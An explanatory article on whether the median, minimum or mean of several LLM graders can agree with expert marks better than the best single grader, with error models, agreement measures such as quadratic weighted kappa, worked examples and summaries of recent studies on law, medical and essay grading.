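# Can the median or minimum of several LLM graders beat the best single grader?

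## Grader ensembles and what it means to beat the best grader

A *grader* is a large language model (LLM) that scores an answer to a question, usually with guidance on what a good answer contains. Much of the literature calls it a "judge". AI developers use graders to evaluate other models' free-form answers, which a simple program can't check, and researchers have tried them on student exams. An *ensemble* is several graders that score the same answer, plus a fixed rule that combines their scores into one. People hope the combined score will agree with human experts better than any of the graders does alone. It sometimes does, depending on the rule, the graders' errors, and what "better" means.

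### What a grader receives and returns

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM graders on German law examinations, a demanding task. Each model received the facts of a legal case, the examination question and a student's written solution. The fullest of the four prompts also included a rubric, which sets out what earns points, and the course instructor's sample solution. The model returned a mark on the German legal scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass at 4. The study judges the model against the *expert mark*, which a human grader had already given each solution.

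Other graders return much less. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a prompt with four main parts: the question, the answer, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and instructions. The grader reasons in text and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect. An optional setting allows partial credit, which counts as 0.5.

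A grader that marks one criterion at a time falls between these two. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models a scanned handwritten answer, the question with a reference answer, and a single line of the rubric. Each model returned a mark between zero and that line's maximum, which was at most 4.

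### Why people combine graders, and how

*RoPoLL* (2026) calls a lone grader a single point of failure. The model may be harsh, favour text from its own model family, or misread an answer. It may also produce malformed output that the surrounding software records as a zero. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large grader with a panel of smaller models from different families. Some software now offers this as a configuration option. The documentation of Microsoft's *Grader* lists the mean, median, minimum and majority vote as built-in rules for combining scores, and suggests the median to protect against one outlier and the minimum for strict checks. MLflow, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, has a built-in minimum but no built-in median.

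Suppose three graders give a law solution 3, 8 and 10 points out of 18.

- The *minimum* is the lowest score, 3.
- The *median* is the middle score, 8.
- The *mean* is the sum divided by three, 7.
- A *majority vote* needs verdicts that can coincide, and here all three scores differ. With the pass mark at 4, the verdicts are fail, pass and pass, so the ensemble passes the student.

The median extends majority voting to scores on a continuous scale, which is why *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by LLMs, uses the median of three graders. If two graders give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, the same as the majority vote, while the mean is 0.67, a score none of them gave.

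### Better than what?

Saying that an ensemble is "better" can mean three things. The ensemble may beat its average member. It may beat its *best member*, the one that agrees most with the expert marks when used alone. Or it may beat the best grader available, which may not be in the ensemble.

Beating the average member is cheap, because for the mean rule and squared error it is a theorem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies ensembles of forecasts, sets out the identity, due to Krogh and Vedelsby. With member scores $x_1, \dots, x_K$, their mean $\bar{x}$ and the true value $y$,

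$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}(x_j-y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}(x_j-\bar{x})^2.$$

The last term measures how much the members disagree, and it can't be negative. So the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree.

If the expert mark is 10, the earlier scores of 3, 8 and 10 have squared errors of 49, 4 and 0, which average 17.7. Subtracting the scores' disagreement around their mean of 7, which is 8.7, leaves 9, the squared error of the mean. That is about half the average member's error, but still worse than the third grader, who was exactly right. The mean is guaranteed to do at least as well as the average member, but not to beat the best one. The median and the minimum lack even the first guarantee. If the scores were 3, 3 and 10, both would return 3, with a squared error of 49 against a member average of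 32.7.

A single answer isn't enough to identify the best member of an ensemble. Al Zubaer and colleagues define the best member as the one with the highest agreement across a whole set of student solutions, under the same prompt. Comparing the ensemble with that member is useful to someone who already has several graders and wonders whether to keep them all or just the strongest. The ensemble can do better or worse than its best member.

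The claim that an ensemble beats the best grader anywhere depends on which other graders are available, so a new model release can make it false without any change in the ensemble. Weak graders may combine into something better than each of them and still lose to a strong outsider. A panel can also beat a strong outsider but not its own best member. In one of the question-answering tests by Verga and colleagues, the panel beat GPT-4, an outsider, but did not beat Haiku, one of its members. So even when the headline result is that a panel "outperforms a single large judge", it may be a panel that its owner should replace with one of its members.

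### A model of a grader's errors

To say when an ensemble should win, one needs some account of how graders go wrong. A simple one is enough. Let $y_i$ be the expert mark for answer $i$ and $m$ the average expert mark. The score that grader $j$ gives is

$$x_{ij} = m + a_j(y_i - m) + b_j + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

The factor $a_j$, the grader's *score range*, stretches or squeezes the expert marks around their average. The *offset* $b_j$ moves all the grader's scores up or down. The *shared error* $u_i$ is a mistake the graders have in common on answer $i$, and the *own noise* $e_{ij}$ is a mistake independent of the other graders' mistakes. Both $u_i$ and $e_{ij}$ average zero over the answers, so leniency common to all the graders counts as offset.

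The second grader above might have arrived at 8, when the expert gave 10, as follows. Suppose the average expert mark is 7. The grader uses half the experts' range, so the 3 points above average become 1.5, giving 8.5. It is also one point too harsh, which lowers the mark to 7.5. The answer's fluency impresses all three graders and earns an undeserved point, which raises the mark to 8.5. The grader then overlooks something the others noticed and takes off half a point, leaving 8.

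*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) borrows a rating model from psychometrics in which every rater, human or LLM, has a "severity", which is the offset with its sign reversed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two graders whose score ranges differ on the same five-point scale. One uses all five points, while the other gives only 3, 4 or 5.

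Shared errors are easy to overlook because they look like consensus. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Own noise is easiest to see when the same grader marks the same answer twice. Tonmoy and colleagues ran each of three fine-tuned models five times with random sampling, and between 50% and 64% of the marks changed at least once, depending on the model. Some of this noise can be removed without an ensemble. An LLM assigns a probability to every score it might give, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average score, weighted by probability, was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. But own noise also includes misreadings that are peculiar to one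 model and recur on every run, and only a different grader can help with those.

The published model closest to the whole equation is probably the one that Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) fit to graders that choose between two answers. It has a slope and an intercept for each grader, a shift that all graders share when the prompt changes, and residual noise. Their method uses no expert labels, so the graders' own consensus takes the place of $y_i$, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* warns that graders "may agree for the same wrong reason". *CyclicJudge* (2026) has the same limitation because it measures each grader's bias against the panel's average, which absorbs any bias that all the graders share. Without expert marks, neither model can distinguish shared error from quality.

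The equation is a simplification. Real scores are often whole numbers and can't go beyond the ends of the scale, and some pairs of graders share more error than others. The equation also doesn't account for a grader's broken output being recorded as a zero, which affects the minimum more than the median.

### How to measure agreement

The experiments repeatedly use four measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance, in points, between the grader's score and the expert's mark. *Exact accuracy* is the share of answers on which the two are identical, so a half-point miss counts the same as a three-point miss. The other two are *rank correlations*, which measure only how closely the grader's ordering of the answers matches the expert's. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, while Kendall's counts the pairs of answers that grader and expert put in the same order and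 subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) is the main measure in the law-examination work and common in automated grading generally. It compares the squared differences between grader and expert with those that would arise by chance:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{u,v}(u-v)^2\,O_{uv}}{\sum_{u,v}(u-v)^2\,E_{uv}}.$$

Here $O_{uv}$ is the share of answers that the grader scored $u$ and the expert marked $v$, and $E_{uv}$ is the share expected if the same scores and marks were paired at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

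The formula hides what QWK responds to, but a little algebra brings it out. Write $m_x$ and $m_y$ for the two averages, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ for the variances, and $s_{xy}$ for the covariance. The numerator of the fraction is the average squared difference, which equals $s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2s_{xy} + (m_x-m_y)^2$. Under random pairing the covariance vanishes, so the denominator is the same expression without $2s_{xy}$. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves

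$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x-m_y)^2}.$$

de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give this form with an extra factor of $n/(n-1)$ on the last term, which adjusts for variances computed from a sample of $n$ answers.

The offset now stands in plain sight, squared, in the denominator. The effect of score range takes one more step. Statisticians know the same expression as Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, and Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives its factorisation: the Pearson correlation multiplied by

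$$\frac{2}{v + 1/v + d^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_x}{s_y}, \quad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x s_y}}.$$

This factor is 1 only if the grader's scores have the same average and spread as the experts' scores, and it is smaller otherwise. Correlation is not affected by either difference, so a grader that gives every student exactly three points too few still has a perfect correlation with the experts.

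The table shows this calculation for five invented graders. The expert marks have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, about the same as in the criminal-law examinations that Al Zubaer and colleagues used.

| Grader | Pearson correlation | Offset | Standard deviation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, perfect | 1.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| B, harsh | 1.0 | −3 | 3.6 | 0.74 |
| C, half the range | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
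| D, harsh with half the range | 1.0 | −3 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| E, noisy | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.80 |

Grader E has a much higher QWK than Grader D, even though E makes real mistakes about individual students and a simple rescaling would correct every one of D's marks.

Something similar happened with a real grader, InternVL3, when Tonmoy and colleagues added a solved example to its prompt. Its offset went from almost zero to −0.57 marks. The Pearson correlation with the examiner hardly changed (0.527 before, 0.521 after) and the rank correlation rose slightly, but QWK fell from 0.507 to 0.463.

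The choice of measure may matter less for human raters. On their data, de Raadt and colleagues usually reached the same conclusion with QWK as with correlations, and they show that QWK and the Pearson correlation stay close when the raters' means and variances are close. That condition fails when a grader is harsh, which lowers the mean, or uses a narrow range of scores, which lowers the variance.

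QWK depends on how much the expert marks vary. On one fisheries question, the best single model in the handwriting study missed the examiner's mark by only about 0.12 on average, yet its QWK was 0.27. This is probably because fisheries students scored 92% on average, which leaves little variation for a grader to track.

Whether an ensemble beats its best member can therefore depend on the measure. The same study combined its three fine-tuned models by averaging two of them and using the third when those two differed by more than one mark. The ensemble's QWK was slightly higher than its best member's, 0.732 against 0.727, but the gap is too small to establish an order. Its mean absolute error was slightly worse, 0.442 marks against 0.435. Its exact accuracy was clearly lower, 52.6% against 60.8%, at least partly because the ensemble rounded its result to quarter marks while the examiner's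 marks sometimes fell in between.

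## What the median and the minimum do to a set of scores

Pick any mark on a scale, such as the 4 points that pass a German law examination. The minimum of several scores reaches 4 only if every grader gives at least 4. The median of an odd number of scores reaches 4 only if more than half of the graders give at least 4. Nothing here depends on the number 4. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $n$ odd, and for any mark $t$,

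$$\min \ge t \iff \text{all } n \text{ scores are} \ge t, \qquad \text{median} \ge t \iff \text{at least } \tfrac{n+1}{2} \text{ scores are} \ge t.$$

So at every cutoff on the scale, the minimum works as a unanimity rule and the median as a majority vote. Of the earlier scores of 3, 8 and 10, all three are at least 3, the minimum, and two are at least 8, the median.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) describes a medical safety test in which five graders rate AI answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm. An answer counts as critical if the median rating for any kind reaches 0.4, which happens when at least three of the five graders give 0.4 or more for that kind of harm.

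When graders are unsure, taking the median makes the more likely outcome even more likely, while taking the minimum always makes a high score less likely. Suppose each of three graders independently gives at least a certain score with probability $p$. The median then reaches that score with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$ and the minimum with probability $p^3$. If $p$ is 0.9, these probabilities are 0.97 for the median and 0.73 for the minimum. If $p$ is 0.1, they are 0.03 and 0.001.

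The median and minimum also give the same result whether scores are converted before or after combining them, as long as the conversion keeps the scores in order. For example, a school can turn points into letter grades before or after taking the median and get the same letter. With the mean, the order of the two steps can change the result.

### Three graders with only their own noise

Suppose the graders have no offset, use the experts' score range, and err only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. They are all equally good, so any one of them can count as the best single grader, with a mean squared error of $s^2$. The table compares one such grader with three ways of combining three of them. In the last two columns, $s$ is 2 points and the expert marks have a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

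| Rule | Average error | Variance of the error | Mean squared error | QWK | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0 | $s^2$ | $s^2$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean of three | 0 | $0.33\,s^2$ | $0.33\,s^2$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median of three | 0 | $0.45\,s^2$ | $0.45\,s^2$ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Minimum of three | $-0.85\,s$ | $0.56\,s^2$ | $1.28\,s^2$ | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The mean does best. The median does slightly worse because it ignores how far away the outer two scores are, but it still cuts a single grader's squared error by more than half. The minimum does worse than a single grader. When $s$ is 2 points, it scores students 1.7 points too low on average.

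The minimum does worse than a single grader on QWK but still beats it on correlation, 0.92 against 0.87, because its scores are less noisy and the shortfall doesn't affect correlation.

The minimum's figures take only a little work to derive. Among three scores, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. Two independent normal errors lie $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $1.13\,s$, apart on average, so the lowest and highest of three lie $1.69\,s$ apart. By symmetry the lowest is half of that, $0.85\,s$, below the right mark. As for the squared errors, sorting three scores doesn't change their total, which averages $3s^2$. The middle score accounts for $0.45\,s^2$, and the lowest and highest share the rest equally:

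$$\frac{3 - 0.45}{2}\,s^2 \approx 1.28\,s^2.$$

This second argument works for any noise that is symmetric around zero, normal or not. If a single grader exceeds the right mark by more than some amount with probability $p$, then $p$ is at most one half, and the majority formula $3p^2 - 2p^3$ is then no larger than $p$. So the median of three is never worse than one grader, which means that the minimum of three is never better. Subtracting the average shortfall would bring the minimum down to $0.56\,s^2$, still behind the median. (Lenient graders are a different case, because their errors don't centre on zero.)

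The mean's advantage over the median depends on the shape of the noise. A Laplace distribution produces more large errors than a normal distribution with the same variance. Under Laplace noise, the median of three scores has a variance of $0.32\,s^2$, slightly lower than the mean's $0.33\,s^2$.

### Five graders, four graders and coarse scales

With five graders and normal noise, the mean's squared error falls to $0.20\,s^2$ and the median's to $0.29\,s^2$. The minimum's rises to $1.80\,s^2$, with an average shortfall of $1.16\,s$, because each extra grader adds another chance of a score that is too low. With two graders, the minimum's mean squared error is exactly $s^2$, the same as a single grader's, so the second grader adds cost without reducing the error.

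An even number of graders has two middle scores, and software can return the lower one, the upper one or their average. With four graders, the lower median reaches a mark if at least three of the scores do, and the upper median if at least two do. Neither is more accurate than the median of three graders. If one of the four scores is removed at random, the median of the remaining three is the upper median when the removed score was one of the lowest two, and the lower median otherwise. By symmetry, the upper and lower medians have the same mean squared error, so each must match the median of three, at $0.45\,s^2$. Averaging the two middle scores reduces the error to $0.30\,s^2$, nearly as low as the median of five.

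The two middle scores from four graders can't always be averaged, for example when graders choose between labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore tests both the upper median, which is the higher of the two middle scores, and the lower median. The four graders split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of the items, depending on the dataset. The upper median was more accurate than both the lower median and a median of three graders on every dataset but one. Symmetric noise would have made the two medians equally accurate, so these graders probably tended to mark low.

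Many graders use far fewer marks than the scale allows. In the medical test, the five graders could give any number between 0 and 1, but each used only 7 to 28 distinct values, and OLMo-32B gave one of three values 98.5% of the time. Ties were therefore common. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that each grader's score equalled the median in 50% to 71% of cases. Those five shares add up to about 3, so on average about three of the five graders gave the median score.

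Suppose three graders give whole-number marks, and each independently gives the expert's mark with probability 0.6, one point too many with probability 0.2, and one point too few with probability 0.2. The median equals the expert's mark 79% of the time. The minimum does so 50% of the time, again worse than a single grader. The mean equals the expert's mark 36% of the time if left unrounded, but 84% if rounded to the nearest whole mark. Even unrounded, the mean has the lowest mean squared error (0.13, against 0.21 for the median and 0.40 for one grader). Rounding can easily change the result of a comparison based on exact accuracy.

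### What one absurd score does

So far every grader has been competent. The risk from incompetent graders can be measured with the *breakdown point*, a term from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the scores you would have to replace to push the result arbitrarily far. Replacing one score is enough to do this to the mean or the minimum, but the median of an odd number of scores requires replacing a majority, such as two out of three or three out of five.

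Suppose three graders, each with its own noise of 2 points, score a law solution that deserves 9, and the software records one grader's garbled output as a zero.

- The minimum is 0, which is 9 points off.
- The mean is 3 points too low on average, and its mean squared error is 9.9.
- The median becomes the lower of the two remaining scores. It is 1.1 points too low on average, and its mean squared error is 4.

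The median keeps the bad score from doing real damage, but its error of 4 on this answer is the same as one working grader would have had. An absurdly high score does much less harm to the minimum, which then also equals the lower of the two good scores.

Such failures are not rare. *RoPoLL*, a study by researchers at Amazon Web Services, ran 13 open-weight graders and found that on average 0.6% of outputs were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another. If three graders fail independently at the 3.4% rate, at least one fails on 9.8% of answers, and each of those answers gets a minimum of zero. Two or more fail on only 0.3% of answers, which then get a median of zero. Anyone using the minimum should first make sure that unreadable outputs count as missing, not as zeros.

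The median removes a single grader's outlying scores whether they are mistaken or correct. In the medical test, one grader, Nemotron-30B, gave privacy-harm scores 2.33 times the ensemble's average, but the median for privacy harm was above zero in at most 1.6% of the answers in any dataset. Nemotron may have been oversensitive, or it may have noticed problems that the other four graders missed.

### The case against the mean

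*RoPoLL* turns the idea of breakdown into an argument against averaging. It uses a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. When grader $j$ scores an answer, it gives a noisy but unbiased score with probability $1 - \alpha_j$. With probability $\alpha_j$ it gives a bad score, from a distribution that can be anything at all. If $y$ is the right mark and $\mu_j$ is the average of grader $j$'s bad scores, then the mean of $N$ graders is off by an average of

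$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,(\mu_j - y).$$

*RoPoLL* concludes from this that the mean has "unbounded bias" if any $\alpha_j$ is above zero, however many graders there are. The proof places one such grader's bad scores at a distance of $NB/\alpha_j$ from the right mark. The formula then gives a bias of exactly $B$, which can be arbitrarily large.

The argument looks much weaker with actual numbers. If one of three graders gives bad scores on 1% of answers, those scores must be 300 points from the right mark to bias the mean by one point, and the law scale has only 18 points. The workshop version of *RoPoLL* itself defines the right mark as lying between 0 and a maximum $K$, and a remark in its appendix assumes that LLM graders' scores are bounded. On such a scale, a bad score is at most $K$ from the right mark, so the bias can't exceed $K$ times the average contamination rate. At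 a rate of 3.4%, the limit is 0.6 points out of 18. On any one answer, a single grader out of three can move the mean by at most a third of the scale.

The claim is true only if the software accepts scores outside the scale. The study's data included a score of −1 on HelpSteer 2, a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. A one-line range check would catch such a score.

The argument still has some merit. If each new grader fails as often and in the same direction as the others, adding graders reduces the effect of each grader's own noise but not the bias. A third of the scale is 6 points on a law examination, enough to fail a student who should pass.

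On a bounded scale, a single grader can also move the median more than the mean, which the breakdown point doesn't capture. If two graders give 0 and 18 on a scale from 0 to 18, the third can put the median anywhere on the scale but can move the mean by only 6 points. The median protects against a bad score only to the extent that the good scores are close together.

#### The geometric median

*RoPoLL* proposes the *geometric median* as a replacement. It applies when each grader returns several scores for an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Each grader's scores define a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the graders' points. An algorithm finds it by starting at the mean and repeatedly replacing the estimate with a weighted average of the graders' points until the estimate settles. Each point's weight is one over its distance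 from the current estimate, so points far from the rest get little weight.

With three graders, if two of the points lie within a distance $r$ of the truth, the geometric median lies within $1.15\,r$ of it, wherever the third point is. When each grader returns a single score, as in most of this literature, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the proposal amounts to using the median.

Taking the median of each attribute separately ignores how a grader's scores combine, and the combination can be strange even when no single score is. Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 on two attributes and a grader gives it 0 and 5. Both are legitimate scores, but the pair is far from where the competent graders cluster.

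#### The experiments

The study tested the mean, the attribute-by-attribute median and the geometric median on three datasets, using ensembles of three graders. The reference scores come from trained human annotators in HelpSteer 2, from human preferences between two answers in HelpSteer 3, and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, so only results on the first two show agreement with people. The researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual scores with four kinds of bad scores and measured the root mean squared error in points on the scale.

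| Bad scores | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's (typically 0.9%) |
| All zeros, or the right scores mirrored | The mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 points of each other |
| Each attribute at random 0 or the maximum, at a 30% rate (HelpSteer 2) | Geometric median 1.18, mean about 1.45 |
| Extreme values far off the scale, at a 40% rate (HelpSteer 2) | Geometric median about 9.2, mean about 4,951 |

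The average's error of 4,951 on a scale from 0 to 4 is the least informative result, because it was possible only without a check for off-scale scores. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is also more than twice the width of the scale. When 40% of scores are bad, two or more of the three scores are bad on 35% of answers, and no median can correct for that. With a range check, neither the average's error nor the geometric median's could exceed 4.

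The random extremes are a fairer test because those scores are on the scale. In that test, the geometric median's error was 19% lower than the mean's, and the attribute-by-attribute median did less well than the geometric median. But the researchers created these failures artificially, and 30% is far above the rate of unreadable outputs they observed. Unreadable outputs, which become zeros, are the only kind of failure whose frequency they measured in real use, and for zeros the choice of rule made little difference.

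The results without any bad scores may be the most useful for a practitioner, because they suggest that guarding against bad scores with a median adds little error when there are none. For a single score with independent normal noise, the theory above predicts that the median's root mean squared error will be 16% higher than the mean's, but the typical increase was 0.9%. A geometric median of several attributes loses less accuracy than an ordinary median, and real graders share part of their errors, which no choice of rule removes.

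In another test, the researchers replaced the real scores with the correct scores plus normally distributed noise. The mean did slightly better than the two medians, which is consistent with the order-statistic results. *RoPoLL* describes its method as "not a universal replacement for the mean" but recommends it as the default.

In the paper's headline comparison, three graders with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, against 1.55 for Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion. Mistral-Large-3 was not one of the three, so the result doesn't show that the ensemble beats its own best member. The test also replaced 30% of every grader's scores with random extremes, which puts a single grader at a disadvantage because it has no other scores to offset a bad one.

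### How often the median and the mean differ

*DLawBench* has data from its own grading of legal consultations on how much the choice of rule matters in ordinary use, which artificial failures can't show. Its three graders are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the share of items on a list that the tested model got right, such as questions a good lawyer would have asked the client. The benchmark uses the median, but its developers also calculated the mean for 168,383 observations scored by all three graders.

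The two rules differed by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on what the graders were scoring. For the two measures that call for the most professional judgement (whether the model asked the right questions, and whether its memo dealt with the right legal issues), about half of the scores would have moved by more than 0.05. For the others it was between a quarter and a third. The largest difference was 0.333. No larger one is possible, because

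$$\text{mean} - \text{median} = \frac{(\text{highest} - \text{middle}) - (\text{middle} - \text{lowest})}{3}.$$

The mean and the median differ most when two graders give 1 and the third gives 0, or the reverse. They are equal whenever the highest and lowest scores are equally far from the middle one, however much the graders disagree.

The developers chose the median as the equivalent of a majority vote, because the scores come from yes-or-no decisions. This is only partly right, because the median of the total scores can differ from the result of a majority vote on each item. Suppose a list has three items and each of three graders ticks a different one. Every grader's score is 0.33, so the median is 0.33, but a majority vote would reject all three items. A true majority verdict requires combining the graders' decisions on each item before adding them up.

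The comparison shows that the choice of rule matters for individual scores, but not which rule is more accurate, because it doesn't check either against expert marks. The choice also complicates *DLawBench*'s own leaderboard, which doesn't use the same rule for every model. A grader doesn't score models from its own company, so models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get the mean of two scores, while all other models get the median of three.

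## Harsh graders, lenient graders and unequal score ranges

Almost all the graders in the calculations above centred on the expert marks and used the experts' full range. Real graders often do neither. Take the noisy grader from the earlier QWK table, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the expert marks, the experts' standard deviation of 3.6 points and a QWK of 0.80. If it also gave every student three marks more, its QWK would be

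$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 3.6^2}{3.6^2 + 3.6^2 + 3^2} = 0.59.$$

Scoring every student three marks lower would reduce QWK by exactly the same amount. If the grader keeps its original average but halves its range, QWK falls to 0.64. If its scores are also shifted by three marks, QWK falls to 0.41. The ranking of the students is the same in every case.

An offset makes a single grader's scores wrong in a predictable way. In an ensemble, the offsets also affect which grader's score the median or minimum returns.

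### Five scripts, two opposite results

Suppose three lenient graders, A, B and C, mark five exam scripts, and a harsh grader, D, can replace C. The last column gives the average distance from the expert mark.

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Script 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mark | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 14 | |
| A | 6 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 1.8 |
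| C | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Minimum of A, B, C | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Median of A, B, C | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Minimum of A, B, D | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Median of A, B, D | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 1.0 |

With the three lenient graders, the minimum easily beats B, the best member. A and B take turns at being three marks too high, and whenever one of them is, the other is only one mark too high. The minimum picks the smaller error every time. The median always returns C's score, so it is exactly as good as C. (By QWK, C is narrowly the best member, at 0.880 against B's 0.875. The minimum beats both with 0.967.)

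Replacing C with D reverses the result. D always gives the lowest score, so the minimum is D's score, which is three marks too low for every student. The median is now the lower of A's and B's scores, which was the minimum before. The result reverses even though C and D both rank the students perfectly.

The mean of A, B and D does better still, with an average error of 0.33, because their offsets of +2.2, +1.8 and −3 nearly cancel. Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Weidmann and colleagues in which an ensemble method wasn't enough to overcome the models' biases, but pairing two LLMs with opposing biases improved the results.

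Offsets alone can't make the minimum or the median beat the best grader. If three graders have constant offsets of 0, +2 and +4 and no other errors, the minimum is always the first grader's score, which ties with the best grader, and the median is always the second's, which is two marks worse. With offsets of −2, 0 and +2, the median ties and the minimum is two marks worse. A rule that returns one of the graders' scores can beat the best grader only if the score comes from different graders on different scripts.

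Each grader's own noise can make the harsher of two graders give the higher score. If their offsets are two marks apart and each grader's noise has a standard deviation of half a mark, this happens on only 0.2% of scripts. If the standard deviation is two marks, it happens on 24%.

Unequal ranges cause a different problem. Suppose the average mark is 8 and three otherwise perfect graders use 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the experts' range. A script that deserves 12 gets 10, 12 and 14, and a script that deserves 4 gets 6, 4 and 2. The median is right for both scripts, but the minimum is two marks too low for both because it takes the strong script's mark from the grader with the narrow range and the weak script's mark from the grader with the wide one.

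### How lenient the graders must be for the minimum to win

The earlier figures for three graders with independent normal noise make it possible to say when the minimum overtakes the median. Let all three be too lenient by $b$, with noise of standard deviation $s$. The leniency adds $b$ to each rule's average error and leaves the variances as they were, so the mean squared errors are

$$\text{median: } b^2 + 0.449\,s^2, \qquad \text{minimum: } (b - 0.846\,s)^2 + 0.559\,s^2.$$

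Multiplying out the minimum's error gives $b^2 - 1.693\,bs + 1.275\,s^2$. The $b^2$ terms cancel, so the minimum has the lower error when $1.693\,bs > 0.827\,s^2$, or

$$b > 0.49\,s.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the graders need to be about one point too lenient. With five graders the threshold rises to $0.65\,s$, because the minimum of five scores is further below their average.

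Each of these graders alone has an error of $b^2 + s^2$. The median has a lower error however lenient or harsh the graders are, and the minimum does once $b$ exceeds $0.16\,s$.

The next table gives the QWK for several offsets, with $s$ at 2 points and the expert marks' standard deviation at 3.6.

| Offset of all three graders | One grader | Median | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
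| 0 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| +1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| +2 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The threshold holds under weaker assumptions than the derivation uses. The graders' leniency can vary from script to script, as long as they vary together. On each script the $b^2$ terms cancel, leaving an expression linear in $b$, so only the average leniency matters. Shared errors drop out for the same reason, as does the effect of a narrow score range common to all the graders.

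Still, the minimum wins here only because it roughly corrects for leniency. It lowers the scores by $0.85\,s$ however lenient the graders are, even if they aren't lenient at all. At an offset of +2 it reaches a QWK of 0.92, but subtracting the offset, if it were known, would give 0.94 with the median or 0.95 with the mean.

### How much real graders differ

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is probably the most systematic comparison of grader set-ups to date. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Each model used three prompts of increasing detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), giving 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale for each task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating of 10 human annotators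 for sentiment or 15 for toxicity.

The offsets were mostly small, averaging 0.07 points in absolute value for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, though one toxicity design was off by 0.76. According to the paper, the choice of model was the dominant source of disagreement. This is clearest for the direction of the offset, as each model tended to err in the same direction on both tasks. The evidence is weaker for the size of the offset, because changing the scale moved the toxicity offset by 0.19 points on average, while changing the model moved it by 0.15. However, most of the scale's effect came from the −3 to 3 format. Without that format, the average effect of changing the scale drops to 0.07, while the effect of changing the model stays at 0.15.

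In a second task, the same ten models judged whether 600 answers to difficult questions matched a verified answer. All 60 designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but they made opposite kinds of mistakes. On the 124 answers where the designs agreed at least 90% of the time but not always, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27 errors, and every one accepted a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Terra made 57, and every one rejected a right answer. Because the minimum requires unanimity, it would repeat all of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes. (The correct labels came partly from the designs' own near-unanimous votes, which probably makes all the graders look somewhat better than they are.)

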